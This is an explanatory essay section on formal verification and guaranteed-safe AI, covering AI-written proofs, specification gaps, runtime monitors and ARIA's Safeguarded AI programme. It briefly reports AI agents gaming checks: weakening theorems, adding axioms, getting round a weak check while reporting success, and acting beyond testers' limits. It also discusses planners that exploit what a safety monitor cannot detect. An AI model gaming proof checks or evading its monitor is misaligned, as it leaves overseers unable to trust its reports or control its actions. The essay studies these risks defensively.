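The assumptions behind encryption also get much harsher testing. The cipher AES won a public competition that began in 1997, and anyone has been free to attack it since. Researchers can do this safely on their own computers, and a weakness in the cipher would affect every copy. No comparable contest tests whether a car can always brake at 6 m/s², and a result for one set of tyres on one road would be little evidence about other tyres or roads. The military red team that attacked a helicopter's software came closer to this kind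 of testing, but it had only six weeks.

On the other hand, engineers can check physical assumptions by measurement. A hundred test stops show how much a car's braking varies, and the car can keep recording its braking in service. Cryptographers cannot take a representative sample of all possible attack algorithms, so they cannot use decades of failed attacks to estimate the probability that the next one will fail.

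### Nature does not search for the worst case

Supporters of the analogy can reply that engineers don't need protection as strong as encryption, because natural faults are not deliberately aimed at a system's weaknesses. If random damage scrambles a message, a 32-bit check code will match by chance only about once in 4.3 billion times. This protects well against noise, but not against an attacker who knows the formula and can calculate a matching code for any false message.

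The same difference affects the stopping car, whose failure model allows two missed sensor readings in a row. A third can cause a collision. If each reading fails independently 1% of the time, the chance that three particular readings in a row all fail is one in a million, but an attacker with a jammer can block all three whenever an obstacle appears.

However, natural failures are often not independent. Fog or low sun can hide an obstacle for many readings in a row, so the real chance of missing it three times in a row may be much closer to 1% than to one in a million. A large fleet also encounters rare events without anyone searching for them. If 100,000 cars each brake 200 times a day, an event that occurs once in a million brakings will occur about 20 times a day.

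Engineers may accept a small probability that a natural failure falls outside their model, if they have measured it. That probability is of little use against an attacker, who will cause the excluded failure deliberately if possible. If a machine faces both natural failures and attackers, engineers need measured failure rates for its parts, and separate reasons to believe that an attacker cannot obtain its keys, reach its sensors or exploit a flaw that all the sensors share. An AI system that searches for gaps in its own safety rules would have to be treated as an attacker, even if nobody built it to cause harm.

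## What more capable AI changes

More capable AI can write proofs that used to take specialists years, which strengthens the case for proving more. It helps less with deciding whether a specification is right, or whether a car's brakes are as strong as a proof assumes. More capable AI is also better at finding whatever the proof left out.

### Cheaper proofs

The usual benchmark for how much work a proof takes is seL4, the verified kernel that contained the attackers on board the Little Bird helicopter. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post by the seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser (microkerneldude), corrects the often-quoted figure of 20 person-years. Only eleven of those went into the proof itself, and the other nine went into reusable tools and libraries. The proof had 165,000 hand-written lines for 8,500 lines of code, and counts that include automatically generated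 proofs are higher. Heiser also cites a finding that proof length grows with the square of the length of the formal statement, so doubling the length of a specification roughly quadruples the length of its proof.

In April 2025 Heiser gave automatic provers, which settle logical formulas without human guidance, "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon verifying anything as complex as seL4. Language models instead write the step-by-step proofs that people used to write. At first they did this badly for kernels. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that general models tested on seL4's own theorems misused one of seL4's main proof commands and cited lemmas that do not exist.

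Elsewhere progress was fast. DafnyBench removes the hints that a verifier needs from working programs and asks a model to restore them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score for a single model rose from about 68% to about 89%. A harder test, *VeriContest* (2026), has 1,006 programming-contest problems in the language Rust, and scores each stage of the work separately. These were the best results among ten models in May 2026:

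| Task | What the model receives | What it has to write | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A description in English | A program | 97.51% |
| Specification | A description in English | A formal specification | 57.16% |
| Proof | The specification and the program | A proof that they match | 13.82% |
| End to end | A description in English | All three | 6.76% |

Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) reported a proof for every problem. Some problems needed several theorems, for a total of 1,325. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proved them in about 35 hours for $1,792, with a median time of 3.4 minutes per theorem. A second run, in which a cheaper model tried each theorem first, cost about a third as much.

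The two results are not directly comparable. The benchmark's designers gave each model one attempt, whereas these agents wrote their proofs in a different language, Lean, and could test drafts for up to three hours. But Serbanuta and colleagues also ran the benchmark's original procedure on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, and Opus 5.5 failed on only one. The figures come from the company that makes the tool.

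Contest problems are short, and *P3* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks of this kind mostly consist of single functions or existing annotated programs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a larger project, in which agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, with 1.6 million lines of specifications and proofs. That is almost ten times as long as the hand-written proof of seL4, although Heiser warns that a proof's length is a poor measure of what it achieves. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that agents wrote and proved, estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. If the same factor applied to seL4, eleven person-years would shrink to between three and seven person-months.

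### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Few people will ever read 1.6 million lines of proof, but as Tegmark and Omohundro argued, nobody needs to if a small, trusted program checks every step.

Suppose an AI system tries to prove the stopping car safe with a less demanding invariant, $d \ge v^2/3b$ instead of $d \ge v^2/2b$. While the car brakes at the rate $b$, the left side shrinks at the rate $v$ and the right side at only

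$$\frac{2v \cdot b}{3b} = \frac{2v}{3}$$

so a car that starts with exactly this distance violates the condition a moment later. The checker rejects the proposal, whether the AI system made an honest mistake or was trying to deceive it.

The checker must also make sure that the AI system proved the right statement. An agent could otherwise weaken the theorem or add its conclusion as an axiom. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if the theorem's text was byte-for-byte identical to the original and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They then checked every proof again in a clean copy. Such precautions are necessary because an agent can get round a weak check and report success, as one did in a case described in *The Prover Is the Judge*.

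Control engineers can use machine learning in the same way. To prove that a machine settles into a steady state, they look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the machine settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, recommends training neural networks to serve as such functions when nobody can write one by hand. A separate program then checks the result.

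AI agents that write complete proofs about hybrid systems, such as cars or aircraft, are harder to find than agents that write software proofs. There is no obvious reason they could not do the algebra. Reproducing the ACAS X proof, which took people hundreds of hours, would be a good test.

### Specifications and assumptions

Someone still has to decide what to prove, and AI has made less progress on this. In the May results, the best model wrote a correct program for almost every contest problem but an adequate specification for only 57%. To count as adequate, a specification had to accept correct results and reject altered ones when the benchmark ran it on examples. Newer models may well do better. The agents that proved all 1,325 theorems do not show whether AI can write adequate specifications, because they started from ones that experts had reviewed.

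Even a simple task is easy to specify badly. Heiser gives the example of sorting a list. A specification might require that the output has the same length as the input, is in order and contains only numbers from the input. A program that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 meets these requirements but is wrong, because each number must also occur as often in the output as in the input.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined how often a "verified" program comes with a useful specification. They used a published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for simple coding tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no formal statement of what the output should be. The verifier had shown little more than that these programs were well formed and would finish. The method had not asked for such statements, so the problem is using the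 acceptance rate to measure correctness.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, in which every proof must refer to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. A weak specification can cause this. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. They treat the failed tests as only an indirect sign of bad specifications, since errors in the tests or tools could also cause them.

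Sometimes the specification omits a whole kind of requirement, such as limits on time and memory. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, but only six passed the contest's tests. Forty-four ran too slowly and two used too much memory. Omitting a time limit would be dangerous in a car, because the stopping proof assumes a new decision at least every 0.3 seconds. A controller whose decisions are always correct but sometimes take a second would break that assumption.

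AI can help with specifications too. In the xv6 project, agents write the specifications of the kernel's internal parts. If two of these conflict, the proof of the overall theorem fails, so people don't have to trust each one, but they still have to judge whether the overall theorem is the right one. For vehicles, Zheng and colleagues suggest that foundation models could extract requirements from documents and point out missing assumptions. They propose checking these suggestions for contradictions and comparing them with how the system behaves. Such checks could miss an omission until the system encounters what was left out, so a specification for the radar at Thule that left out the moon could have passed them until the moon rose.

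The effort of checking physical assumptions is the hardest to reduce. AI may analyse brake tests faster, but someone still has to run them on real roads with worn tyres. Suppose the proof for a machine takes 11 person-years, and specifying and measuring take another four. If the proof effort falls by a factor of 30 and nothing else changes, the total drops from 15 person-years to about 4.4, and specifying and measuring make up more than 90% of it. Reducing the proof effort further could then save less than 0.4 person-years.

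### Planners that exploit errors in the model

A safety model can be accurate enough for one controller and inadequate for a better one, even if the machine and the road stay the same. Suppose the stopping car has a monitor that assumes the brakes can slow it at 6 m/s². A cautious controller travelling at 15 m/s starts to brake 40 m from an obstacle. A planner that minimises travel time keeps going until the monitor intervenes, just under 24.87 m from the obstacle. Both stop in time on a dry road. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², braking takes 28.1 m, so the planner hits the obstacle while the cautious controller still stops in time.

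Suppose that on one approach in 100, the monitor's model is wrong about the road, and braking at the last permitted moment causes a crash. A controller that brakes that late on one approach in 100, regardless of the weather, crashes about once in 10,000 approaches. The planner brakes that late every time, so it crashes once in 100. This happens even if the planner has no information about the model's error, because it always uses up the spare distance that protected the other controller.

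A planner that compares many options adds to the problem. Suppose the model wrongly approves one plan in 1,000, and these plans look the most attractive because they leave out a costly precaution. If the errors are independent, a planner that compares $N$ plans will choose one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

which is 1% for ten plans, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. The better the planner searches, the more its choices concentrate where the model is wrong.

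More capable AI undermines failure models built for random faults. Engineers may have measured how rarely a machine leaves the conditions its proof assumes, but that rate depends on the controller they measured it with. A more capable planner might also learn what its monitor cannot detect and exploit it, as an attacker would. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test acted beyond the limits their testers had assumed.

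Those incidents involved software agents with access to computers, so they are only indirect evidence about vehicles. The argument is also limited, because a planner seeks out an error only if doing so helps it reach its goal. A controller that has learned to imitate careful drivers and does not search for better plans will mostly stay in situations those drivers encountered.

The theorem about a runtime monitor still holds when the planner is capable, but the evidence is weaker for those assumptions that the planner can influence. On public roads, for example, a planner can choose an icy short cut with less grip than the monitor assumes. It cannot choose a road with less grip on a closed test track, and it cannot change the speed of light anywhere. Engineers can design the monitor for the worst conditions the planner could choose, though this makes the monitor more conservative in all other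 conditions.

### How ARIA changed its plans

The largest public attempt to build guaranteed safe AI, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, has moved away from physical machines as AI has improved. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only with a proof about its effects on the world.

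The plan used the three components of guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. AI models would help experts write the first two, and people would audit every change. One example specification required the AI system to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Another AI model would search for a proof that the system meets the specification.

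The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI systems that could pass the check, and applications such as balancing electricity grids. The applications were to be in fields that scientists already understood well and where small differences in starting conditions do not make every prediction unreliable. This excludes many of the open environments that worry sceptics. By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

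ARIA dropped the machine-learning part first. It had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation, but in ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he would probably have selected no applicant. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave this view some support, reporting that general coding agents outperformed specialised proof systems.

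According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA will not go ahead with the planned second phase of funding for cyber-physical applications, though projects from the first phase will run to completion. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it for general use. It says AI progress has disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that the need for reliable tools is most urgent in cybersecurity.

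Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, gives two reasons for the new direction in the revised thesis. AI advanced faster than expected, and international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers became less likely. The programme therefore moved the £18 million to its tools and now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices.

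None of these reasons is that proofs about physical machines turned out to be impossible. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple also said that results come faster in information technology, which matters more if AI is about to change society. The new projects are also in a field where engineers have more practice specifying what an attacker can do. In its *Safeguarded AI* funding call, ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and these are much easier to state for a network protocol than for a street.

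In the revised thesis, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions. People will have to audit these carefully, which is the harder part of the work. She leaves open how much AI can help, because that depends on how reliable the models are and whether people can still steer them by 2030. Control systems for energy, transport and medical devices remain a later goal, but the programme is due to end in 2027.
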